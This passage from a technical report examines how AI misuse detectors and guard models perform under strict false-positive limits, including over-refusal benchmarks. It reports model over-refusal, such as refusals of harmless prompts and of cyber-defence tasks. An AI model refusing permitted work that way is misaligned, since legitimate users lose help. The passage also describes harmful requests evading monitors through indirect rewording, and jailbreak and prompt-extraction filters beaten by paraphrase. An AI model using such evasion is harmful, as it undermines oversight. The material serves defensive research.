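3. Take a majority vote of those sets as the final entry.

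The final entry scored well above chance on the 4,000 labels behind the public score, but it was right only about half the time on 8,000 other labels. When k candidates are fixed in advance and tested on n examples, the gap between measured and true performance grows at most like √(ln k / n). When each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the gap can grow like √(k/n). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes that in that case the usual guarantee is worthless once there are as many tests as examples.

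Reuse weakens a test more when the developer learns more each time. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that b bits of feedback can lead to at most 2^b outcomes. One can therefore list every candidate that any sequence of answers could produce, treat the list as fixed in advance, and use its length as k. The table does this for a developer who tests 100 versions of a rule on 10,000 harmless examples.

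| What the developer learns after each version | Possible candidates | 95% upper bound on FPR of a version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 100 are written | 100 | 0.08% |
| Whether it passed | about 2^100 | 0.7% |
| One harmless example that it matched | about 10,000^100 | 9% |

These are worst cases, and an honest developer making sensible repairs will usually do much better. But developers normally fix a rule by looking at the example it failed on, and that kind of feedback weakens the guarantee most.

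Both 2015 papers propose restricting the feedback. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. In Thresholdout, the method from Dwork and colleagues, the developer does all the work on a training set. If a result also holds on the hidden test set, the developer learns only that it held; otherwise, the developer receives a score with noise added. For the gate, this means keeping a second benign set hidden from the developer.

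The evidence on how much harm reuse does in practice is mixed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that when other researchers built new versions of well-known test sets, most improvements carried over, although absolute accuracy fell.

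That is only partly reassuring for a zero-error gate. A competition only has to rank entries correctly, but passing the gate is meant to show that the absolute error rate is very close to zero, where a difference of even half a percentage point matters. More detailed feedback is also riskier. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks using either a single overall score or separate scores for each task. In 95% of trials with task scores, the attacker's entry came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data, compared with 49% of trials with the single score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

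Automated rule-writing could make overfitting to the benign set more common, because a program can revise and retest a rule far more often than a person can. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a data classifier for 200 rounds, and accepted or rejected each change using the same evaluation set. With existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve performance on new data. Their own method, which reports only which change, if any, was accepted and requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on, cut that share to 0% and produced final classifiers that were about as good. The experiment measured accuracy, not false alarms, but an AI system that rewrites a detection rule until it passes a fixed benign set is also testing repeatedly on the same data.

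### Thresholds from curated prompts meet real users

Tehabsim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on AI misuse detectors. They compared MTK with three other detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with 1,600 stored reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful.
- GradSafe compares the changes that a prompt would cause in the model's parameters during training with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
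- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe learns to separate the same harmless and harmful prompts that MTK stores.

They added a simple baseline that flags text to which the model assigns low probability. They ran all five on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of jailbreaks. The false-positive budgets were 5% and 1%, so the results don't cover a budget of zero.

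Each detector's threshold was first set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's rate on Llama-2 stayed near 5% on other Dolly prompts. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless requests, depending on the model. At 10 million harmless requests a day, that is 1.2 to 2.7 million false flags instead of the intended 500,000. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector–model pairs exceeded the 5% target.

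With a sample of only 200 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 9% by chance alone, but most of the measured rates were higher than that. Thresholds set on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts also gave MTK fewer false alarms, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

Part of the cause for MTK and the probe was that their harmless reference prompts included 300 from Dolly. The researchers had removed exact overlaps, but other Dolly prompts were still unusually similar to the reference prompts and scored lower than real users' prompts. This made the threshold too low. A benign set can break the rule against reusing data even when no example appears twice.

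Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to around 5%, but at the cost of detection. MTK's average recall over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of its apparent strength had come from flagging too much of everything. At a 1% budget, average recall was lower still:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
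|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Improbable-text baseline | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

No internal detector averaged above 41.6%, although the highest average AUROC was 0.96. The table does not rank the detectors fairly, because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for some models.

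The averages also hide families that a detector misses almost completely. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on it. On Llama-2, one family's scores were bunched just below MTK's threshold, so raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased recall for that family from 11% to 100%. When scores bunch like this, a few harmless examples near the threshold can determine whether a detector catches all of an attack family or almost none.

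Changing the stored reference prompts had just as large an effect. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling that family, then recalibrated the threshold to a 5% false-positive rate. The figures are averages over three versions of the reference set.

| Model | Recall for that family, before | After | Average recall for the other eleven, before | After |
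|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Swapping in ordinary harmful prompts instead left recall for the family close to zero on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the change came from the type of example. Recall for the other families fell on every model, so a developer who fixes one gap this way has to measure recall for those families again.

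Mistral's recall for the family also ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts were randomly drawn. The settings supplied with MTK ranked first or second by average AUROC among about 50 random draws on all four models, so results from those settings alone probably overstate typical performance.

The attackers in these tests used published jailbreaks and did not adapt to the detectors, so recall would likely be lower against a determined attacker. But recall here is the share of attack prompts flagged, and many of those prompts may not have produced anything dangerous. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

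A detector whose threshold is set on a fixed benign set can both miss misuse and raise false alarms. One odd harmless example in the set can push a zero-false-positive threshold above the scores of most misuse, while a kind of harmless request missing from the set can score higher still and trigger false alarms every day. The improbable-text baseline had similar problems at a 5% false-positive budget. With its threshold set on Dolly, it flagged 17.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts on Vicuna and caught only 22.6% of the attacks.

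## Over-refusal benchmarks as the benign set for AI safeguards

Ordinary traffic contains few harmless prompts that resemble misuse, so a crude detector can pass a test on it. Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Researchers first made them to measure how often chat models refuse requests they should answer, but they also work as a benign set for misuse detectors because they expose detectors that merely react to keywords. Requiring zero false positives on these benchmarks makes a detector miss far more misuse than requiring it on ordinary traffic, because the benchmark prompts are so similar to real misuse.

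### How researchers build the benchmarks

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest and smallest of the main benchmarks. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmless meaning, as in killing a Python process (stopping a computer program). Others set violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or request private details about a fictional character. Every prompt is a single English question. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts, so the researchers added 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They changed as little of a safe prompt as possible to make each one, for example by replacing the Python process with a person.

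OR-Bench is much larger because language models wrote and labelled it. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, used this procedure:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and deception.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal.
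3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every rewritten prompt, and the majority decided whether it was safe.
4. If the judges rejected a prompt, a model without safety restrictions answered it. The prompt still went into the benchmark if the judges considered the answer safe.

This produced 80,000 prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts tests whether a model still refuses real misuse.

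XSB, the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark, extends XSTest to twelve prompt types, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, had language models draft the prompts, corrected them by hand and marked the words most likely to cause a refusal. They also made a multi-turn version with 20 prompts in each of 30 scenarios, such as a translation exercise or a magical world. Many of those prompts are safe only within their scenario. A detector that reads one message at a time misses that context, so it could meet a zero-false-positive requirement on this set only by allowing the same words in any conversation.

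### Early results and later scores

In 2023, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, cut these figures to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 16 safe prompts, 13 of which asked for private details about fictional characters. Mistral 7B fully refused only two safe prompts, but it also answered most of the unsafe ones.

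Refusal rates on OR-Bench's hard subset ranged from 99.8% for Claude 2.1 to 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Across three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

Models from 2025 make few mistakes on XSTest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores of 0.97 for GPT-5, 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores cover all 450 prompts, safe and unsafe, so they don't show how many errors were false refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page classes the benchmark as saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

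Researchers disagree about whether reducing false refusals makes models less safe. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing safe prompts and refusing toxic ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers. The two studies tested different models and measured safety differently. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a reply to a toxic prompt as safe if it contained nothing harmful, even when the model hadn't refused.

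Their results on OR-Bench show how little a low refusal rate proves:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A developer who allows at most 0.5% false refusals would accept DeepSeek-R1-7B and reject Qwen-2.5-7B, which is far safer and wrongly refuses only slightly more often. A limit of zero would reject all four models.

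### How developers use the benchmarks

Many papers report over-refusal only as a score. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a model's average refusal rate on 962 hand-filtered OR-Bench prompts and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests a detector instead, reporting the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that an activation probe flags before and after an update to the model it monitors.

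*RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology, combines both kinds of error in one score by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on dual-use ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses both kinds of prompt at the same rate scores 0. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, run by AppliedScientific, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 refuse almost nothing and score 0.01. Both would do very well on a test that measured only false refusals.

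Other researchers use the prompts to set thresholds. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that flags a prompt if any of three signals exceeds its threshold. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of 450 harmless prompts from XSTest and AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. At 5% per signal, the combined detector flagged about 14%. To guarantee a combined limit of 5%, they had to allow each signal only a third of that, or about 1.7%.

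Developers can also train on prompts of this kind, and at least one guard model has learned from OR-Bench examples.

None of these papers requires zero flags on an over-refusal benchmark or makes a score a condition of release. Developers may still set such conditions privately. Cui and colleagues note that the developers of recent models such as Llama 3 replaced XSTest with test sets that outsiders cannot see. Estimates of how much misuse a zero-flag requirement would let through therefore have to come from results at looser settings.

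### What hard prompts reveal about detectors

Work on prompt injection shows why a benign set needs hard examples. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors and a set of keyword rules on 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, attacks or the instructions given to models. They took 872 of these from public collections of chats and instructions and wrote the other 600.

The keyword rules flagged none of the about 1,850 harmless prompts in an ordinary test set (a precision of 1.0), so they would have passed a zero-false-positive requirement. The 3/n bound on their false-positive rate for similar prompts would be below 0.2%. But they flagged 23% of the hard harmless prompts and caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set. A developer who looked only at false alarms on ordinary prompts would have preferred these rules to all three detectors that Shire and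 Kim trained.

The best trained detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, caught 98% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. At its default threshold, it flagged 31% of the hard prompts from public collections and 48% of those the researchers wrote. A stricter threshold could not fix this, because about a third of all the hard prompts scored above 0.9 in the run that Shire and Kim examined. They looked for a threshold that would flag no more than 10% of the public prompts while keeping F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 0.95 or above. None of the three trained detectors had such a threshold, and the lowest average rate they could reach was 22.6%.

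Four detectors from other developers flagged between 15% and 80% of the hard prompts. The two with the lowest rates, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

False alarms and missed attacks also rose independently when the subject changed. These are the results for a smaller trained detector, based on DistilBERT, with 250 harmless prompts and 250 attacks for each subject:

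| Subject | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% |
| Computer code | 43.5% | 2.9% |

False alarms on legal prompts varied widely between training runs. Testing on harmless legal prompts would still reveal them, but it would not reveal the missed attacks in code.

Shire and Kim then retrained the two language-model detectors with 419 more harmless prompts, similar to the ones they had written for the test but not overlapping with them. The DeBERTa detector's false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the 600 written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The 0.1% is an average over five training runs, and the reported spread implies that four runs flagged none of the 600 and one flagged three. Four of the five retrained detectors would therefore have met a literal zero-error requirement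 on 600 hard prompts, even though the five still flagged almost a third of the public prompts on average. Adding more examples of the same kind made no clear difference. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts like the public ones would help.

### Why a zero here exempts real misuse

The harmless prompts in over-refusal benchmarks are designed to resemble misuse. In XSTest, a safe prompt and its unsafe contrast may differ by a word or two, and every harmless prompt in OR-Bench began as a harmful one. A detector that gives similar texts similar scores will score many of these harmless and harmful prompts alike, so a developer who doesn't allow it to flag the harmless prompts also prevents it from flagging misuse that resembles them.

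With written rules, this mostly exempts requests on the same subject. With a score threshold, it exempts low-scoring requests on any subject.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, provide figures for a threshold. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability in answer to a question set by the developer, here whether a prompt is harmful. They put it in front of a small chat model and tried 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and all 450 from XSTest. Their counts show what Jev blocks at two thresholds:

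| Threshold | AdvBench, blocked | XSTest unsafe, blocked | XSTest safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 517 of 520 (99.4%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 24 of 250 (9.6%) |
| 0.90 | 510 of 520 (98.1%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |

The stricter threshold let through 7 more AdvBench prompts and 30 more of XSTest's unsafe prompts. AdvBench prompts are blatant, with an average score of 0.98, while XSTest's unsafe prompts average 0.87. A developer who measured recall only on AdvBench would conclude that the stricter threshold barely reduces it.

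Even at a threshold of 0.90, Jev blocked one safe prompt. To block no safe prompts, the threshold would have to be above that prompt's score, and Jev would then catch at most 75.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, probably fewer. For example, a safe question about a judo technique scored 0.88, higher than two questions about shooting people that XSTest labels unsafe, which scored 0.78 and 0.47.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari set limits of 4% and 10% on the share of safe prompts refused. When they used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold that met the 10% limit, the system refused 14% of the safe prompts in the other 40%. They also tried a second check, in which Jev reviewed the chat model's replies to prompts with middling scores. With the system tuned to refuse 4% of safe prompts both with and without the second check, adding it cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 4.6% to 3.9%.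 On the held-out prompts, the share was 2.8% with or without it.

Not every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari read 40 replies that the chat model, running without Jev's protection, gave to harmful prompts. They judged 34 of the replies harmful.

A developer may also have good reason to block some prompts that XSTest labels safe. Röttger and colleagues suggest that refusing some requests for unsafe content in fiction may be worthwhile, because people use fictional settings to get around safeguards. Requiring zero flags on XSTest would prevent a developer from blocking such prompts.

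### Prompts that people do not agree are harmless

A zero-error gate treats every label in the benign set as correct. For *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge a random tenth of the prompts in several benchmarks. By majority vote, the volunteers judged about half of the supposedly harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset to be harmful. They were almost evenly split on nearly a third, including a request for help making a replica university degree as a prop, which half of them saw as possible diploma fraud. They agreed with XSTest's labels much more often, with 17% of them on average calling a safe prompt harmful.

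Cui and colleagues decided against using ordinary workers as judges because the workers often lacked the knowledge to assess a prompt. In their comparison, the three-model vote was right 93% of the time and human experts 94%. The volunteers also judged whether a prompt was toxic, which is not quite the same as whether a model should refuse it. The volunteers' votes therefore don't prove that half of the labels are wrong.

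The way Cui and colleagues chose the hard subset could still have concentrated harmful prompts in it. They estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful, which would be roughly 1,450 in a collection of 80,000, more than the whole hard subset contains. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so a subset made up of refused prompts should contain a much higher share of harmful prompts than the full collection.

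If nine of the 1,000 hard prompts were typical harmful requests, average recall under a zero-error gate would be at most 10%, by the 1/(k + 1) rule for mislabelled examples. Borderline harmful requests would probably reduce recall less.

*CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disputes over XSTest to ambiguous wording and overcautious judges, not to systematic mislabelling. But defective labels are common across AI safety benchmarks. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reviews 311 items from 24 benchmarks one by one and attributes 79 to errors by Jev and 135 to defects in the labels or scoring.

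Careful checking reduces the problem. In PIDS-Bench, two reviewers independently labelled 200 of the hard prompts and agreed in 199 cases on whether the prompt was benign. But the first reviewer judged three of the 200 not clearly benign. At that rate, the full set would contain about 22 such prompts, and a detector that flagged any of them would fail a zero-error gate.

### Small, narrow and ageing test sets

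XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to support a claim of almost no false alarms. A single flag is a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and even with no flags, the 95% upper bound on the true rate (3/n) is 1.2%. Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses, but that a good score doesn't necessarily show general strength.

The prompts are also narrow in style. XSTest has no long documents, conversations or prompts in other languages, and a change of format alone can make a detector flag harmless prompts. In PIDS-Bench, the DeBERTa detector flagged 38% of the hard harmless prompts as written. When Shire and Kim reformatted a sample of them, for example by wrapping them in data like a tool's output or surrounding them with other text, it flagged 81%. Narrow prompts are also a concern when setting thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors and found that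 thresholds carried over better between two collections of real users' prompts than from a curated collection to either one.

OR-Bench's hard subset is also biased toward prompts that models refused in 2024, and a new detector will make different mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues ran their sample of XSTest and OR-Bench prompts through five models, only nine of the prompts that volunteers considered harmless were refused by three or more models. Requiring zero false positives on such a set can stop a new detector from flagging the borderline requests that older models refused, while leaving most of its own false positives undiscovered.

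Public prompts also become less informative once developers can train on them. XSTest has been available since 2023, so a near-perfect score may mean that a model understands context better, or that it has seen these questions or similar ones. In PIDS-Bench, retraining detectors on examples similar to the test prompts, but not on the prompts themselves, removed almost all false alarms on one part of the test without improving the other.

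New prompts can reveal wrongful refusals that older ones no longer do. Zhang and colleagues built a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps those that a model wrongly refuses. Ten models wrongly refused an average of 63.6% of the resulting 1,855 prompts. In the earlier test with volunteers, three of the five models wrongly refused none of the sampled XSTest prompts. Because the program searched for refusals, its results don't estimate the rate of false alarms in everyday use, but they show that models can do well on XSTest and still refuse many other harmless requests.

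## Which harmful requests strict AI monitors miss

Strict monitors are most likely to miss harmful requests that are worded indirectly, which are also the ones AI models are most likely to answer. Karne measured this at small non-zero false-positive rates. There is less evidence that strict monitors also miss requests that no keyword rule covers, dual-use requests that are harmless from most senders, and misuse spread over several messages or accounts.

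### The same request in three wordings

Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents no harm, so Karne measured recall separately on the requests that a model answers and those it refuses. The test used 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each had an indirect wording that implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one that spells out the harm. One of the three was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models then checked that all three asked for the same thing in the same detail.

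Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model to be protected, received each version of a request eight times. A version counted as answered if any of the eight replies gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one.

Karne tested four text guards, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations with its average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table's last column shows how many of the 344 requests had at least one wording that the monitor missed and the model answered.

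| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Recall on indirect requests the model refused | Recall on indirect requests the model answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
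| Attention probe | 45% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught a smaller share of the indirect requests that the model answered than of those it refused. Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of the indirect requests that the model answered, but a developer who tested it only on blunt requests would measure 94% recall. AUROC also hides the problem, because it was at least 0.83 on indirect requests for six of the seven monitors.

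The pattern held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. It refused 470 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were worded more softly. The best text guard missed 195 of those 470.

### Whether indirect requests are milder

Karne graded each answer against the original request instead of the softened wording, because an indirect request might be a milder one that the model would be right to answer and the monitor right to let through. Two automated graders agreed that the model had given at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people who read a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

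The answered requests might also be harder to detect for another reason: the model might answer mild requests and refuse severe ones. Karne split the requests into eight categories, such as violence and fraud, and found that the text guards together caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category, though severity could still vary within a category.

Some indirect versions may look innocent on their own, and a monitor that reads only the request would then have little evidence of the aim. Two people judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of a sample of 100, but they saw the versions side by side, so their judgements don't show whether anyone could recognise the aim from the indirect wording alone. All seven monitors worked from the request, so the results also don't show how many of the harmful answers a monitor that reads replies would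 have caught.

The requests don't represent all misuse either. They are single messages in English, and they exclude 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the rewriting model refused to reword.

### What the threshold explains

A looser threshold catches more of the 344 requests, but how many more depends on the monitor. The table shows how many each monitor missed at three false-positive rates.

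| Monitor | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 108 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 107 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 93 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 170 |

Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard vary between runs, which probably explains why it missed 162 requests here and 153 in the main test. At its loosest setting, it flagged 7.2% of harmless prompts instead of 10%.

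The strict threshold causes most of WildGuard's misses. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272 requests at a 10% false-positive rate, so its main problem is scoring indirect requests too low. All seven monitors caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones at every false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10%. The gap narrowed as the thresholds loosened. WildGuard's recall on refused requests was 2.7 times its recall on answered requests at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and 1.1 times at 10%.

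Karne did not test a threshold that flags none of the 10,000 harmless prompts. That threshold would be at least as high as the one that flags ten of them, so with the same scores, each monitor would miss at least as many harmful requests as in the 0.1% column. WildGuard would miss at least 298, and Qwen3Guard would miss all 344.

The harmless prompts used to set the thresholds also affect the number of misses. Karne also set the thresholds on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, where the monitors raised more false alarms. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% there required stricter thresholds, and WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258.

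At its original 1% threshold, WildGuard flagged none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark. It would have met a zero-false-positive requirement on XSTest while missing 177 of the 344 harmful requests.

### Why a second monitor adds little

Developers often combine monitors, hoping one will catch what another misses. If a flag from either monitor counts, each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false-positive rate at 1%. With that limit, the best of the 21 pairs missed 163 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184. Karne also tried averaging the two monitors' rankings of each request. Only one pair beat the best single monitor this way, missing 133 requests.

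In 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors, both missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. This is probably because all the monitors, like the model they protect, treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured how harmful each request looked inside Gemma by comparing its activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. For the 344 requests, this measure was 3.8 standard deviations lower for the softer wording that the model answered than for the blunt wording it refused.

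Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the request text alone. Adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions raised the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. The same difference calculated from harmless prompts raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. A bluntness signal can therefore trigger a flag even when it comes from harmless text. Karne tested only one guard and considers the result consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

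### Training a guard on different wordings

To see whether training could remove this weakness, Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. The model had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that Qwen3Guard flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts. The last column covers 24 sets of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard had not seen in training.

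| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus 1,350 OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
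| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

Adding the OR-Bench prompts to the training data cut recall from 42% to 4%, while false alarms on XSTest fell only from 13.7% to 9.6%. OR-Bench prompts are harmless, but they are worded indirectly and touch on harmful subjects. Nearly all the harmful training requests in their original wording were direct or blunt. Indirect wording therefore almost always came with the label "harmless", and the guard learned to treat it as a sign of safety. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means.

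After training on the harmful requests in all three wordings, the guard learned the opposite shortcut, treating indirect wording as a sign of harm. It began to flag 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because only harmful examples had been deliberately reworded to be indirect. When both harmful and harmless examples came in all three wordings, the wording no longer predicted the label. False alarms on harmless indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, while recall stayed at 89%.

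The guard still flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe prompts because few of its harmless training examples contained words like "kill". In another version, Karne added harmless requests containing such words, again in three wordings, and penalised the guard for changing its scores on harmless examples. This reduced false alarms on XSTest to 4.8% and left recall almost unchanged at 88%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, this last version caught 60% of the answered indirect requests and flagged 0.0% of the safe XSTest prompts. The original guard caught none of the requests at that rate. A strict limit on false alarms therefore reduces detection much less when the detector has learned to look past a request's wording.

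The training results were similar for Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. Training it on three wordings for both harmful and harmless requests raised its recall from 5% to 91%, but it then flagged 30% of the safe XSTest prompts.

These experiments used OR-Bench for training, not as a test the guard had to pass. But a developer who keeps retraining a guard until it flags nothing in an over-refusal benchmark could easily teach it the same shortcut.

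### Harmful requests that no keyword rule covers

Maiorano's first keyword rules raised no false alarms on 100 neutral prompts and flagged every test line built from their own keywords. However, the rules aimed at manipulated prompts matched none of 50 AdvBench requests. By the 3/n rule, their recall on requests of that kind could be at most about 6%.

In Maiorano's own software, the broadened rules caught about 30 of the 50 requests. In OpenSearch, a working log-search system, they caught only 15, because it could not use some of the patterns as written. They caught 7 of 50 requests from HarmBench, which also covers subjects the rules were not written for, such as making chemicals. In OpenSearch, they flagged 2 of 26 harmless prompts.

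Maiorano also converted eight rules for detecting website attacks to run in OpenSearch, but the conversion broke them. The broken rules flagged none of 50 harmless log entries, so a test that measured only false alarms would have accepted them.

Fixed lists of phrases also fail when an attacker changes the wording. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter that refuses any request containing certain stock jailbreak phrases. The filter stopped every jailbreak in an initial test. On a larger set of attacks, rewording by a language model lowered the filter's block rate by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions. Rewording did not affect limits on the number and length of requests, since they don't depend on wording. The experiment used simulated chatbots and did not measure false alarms.

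### Requests that are harmless from most senders

Some misuse looks exactly like legitimate work. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker and a security analyst can submit the same malicious code, so a filter that checks only the code cannot distinguish them.

Requiring zero false positives on a benign test set tends to exempt whole kinds of dual-use requests from detection. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless requests is of one such kind, and the detector gives every request of that kind the same score. A random set of 1,000 harmless requests then has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly does. If the test set contains one, the detector can't flag any request of that kind without breaking the requirement, whoever sends it. A 1% false-positive limit could allow the detector to flag them all, because they make up only 0.1% of harmless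 traffic.

Flagging all the harmful requests that strict monitors miss would also block many legitimate users. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites a test on 2,390 tasks from a US student cyber-defence competition. Models refused 43.8% of the tasks that involved securing a system and 34.3% of those that involved analysing malware.

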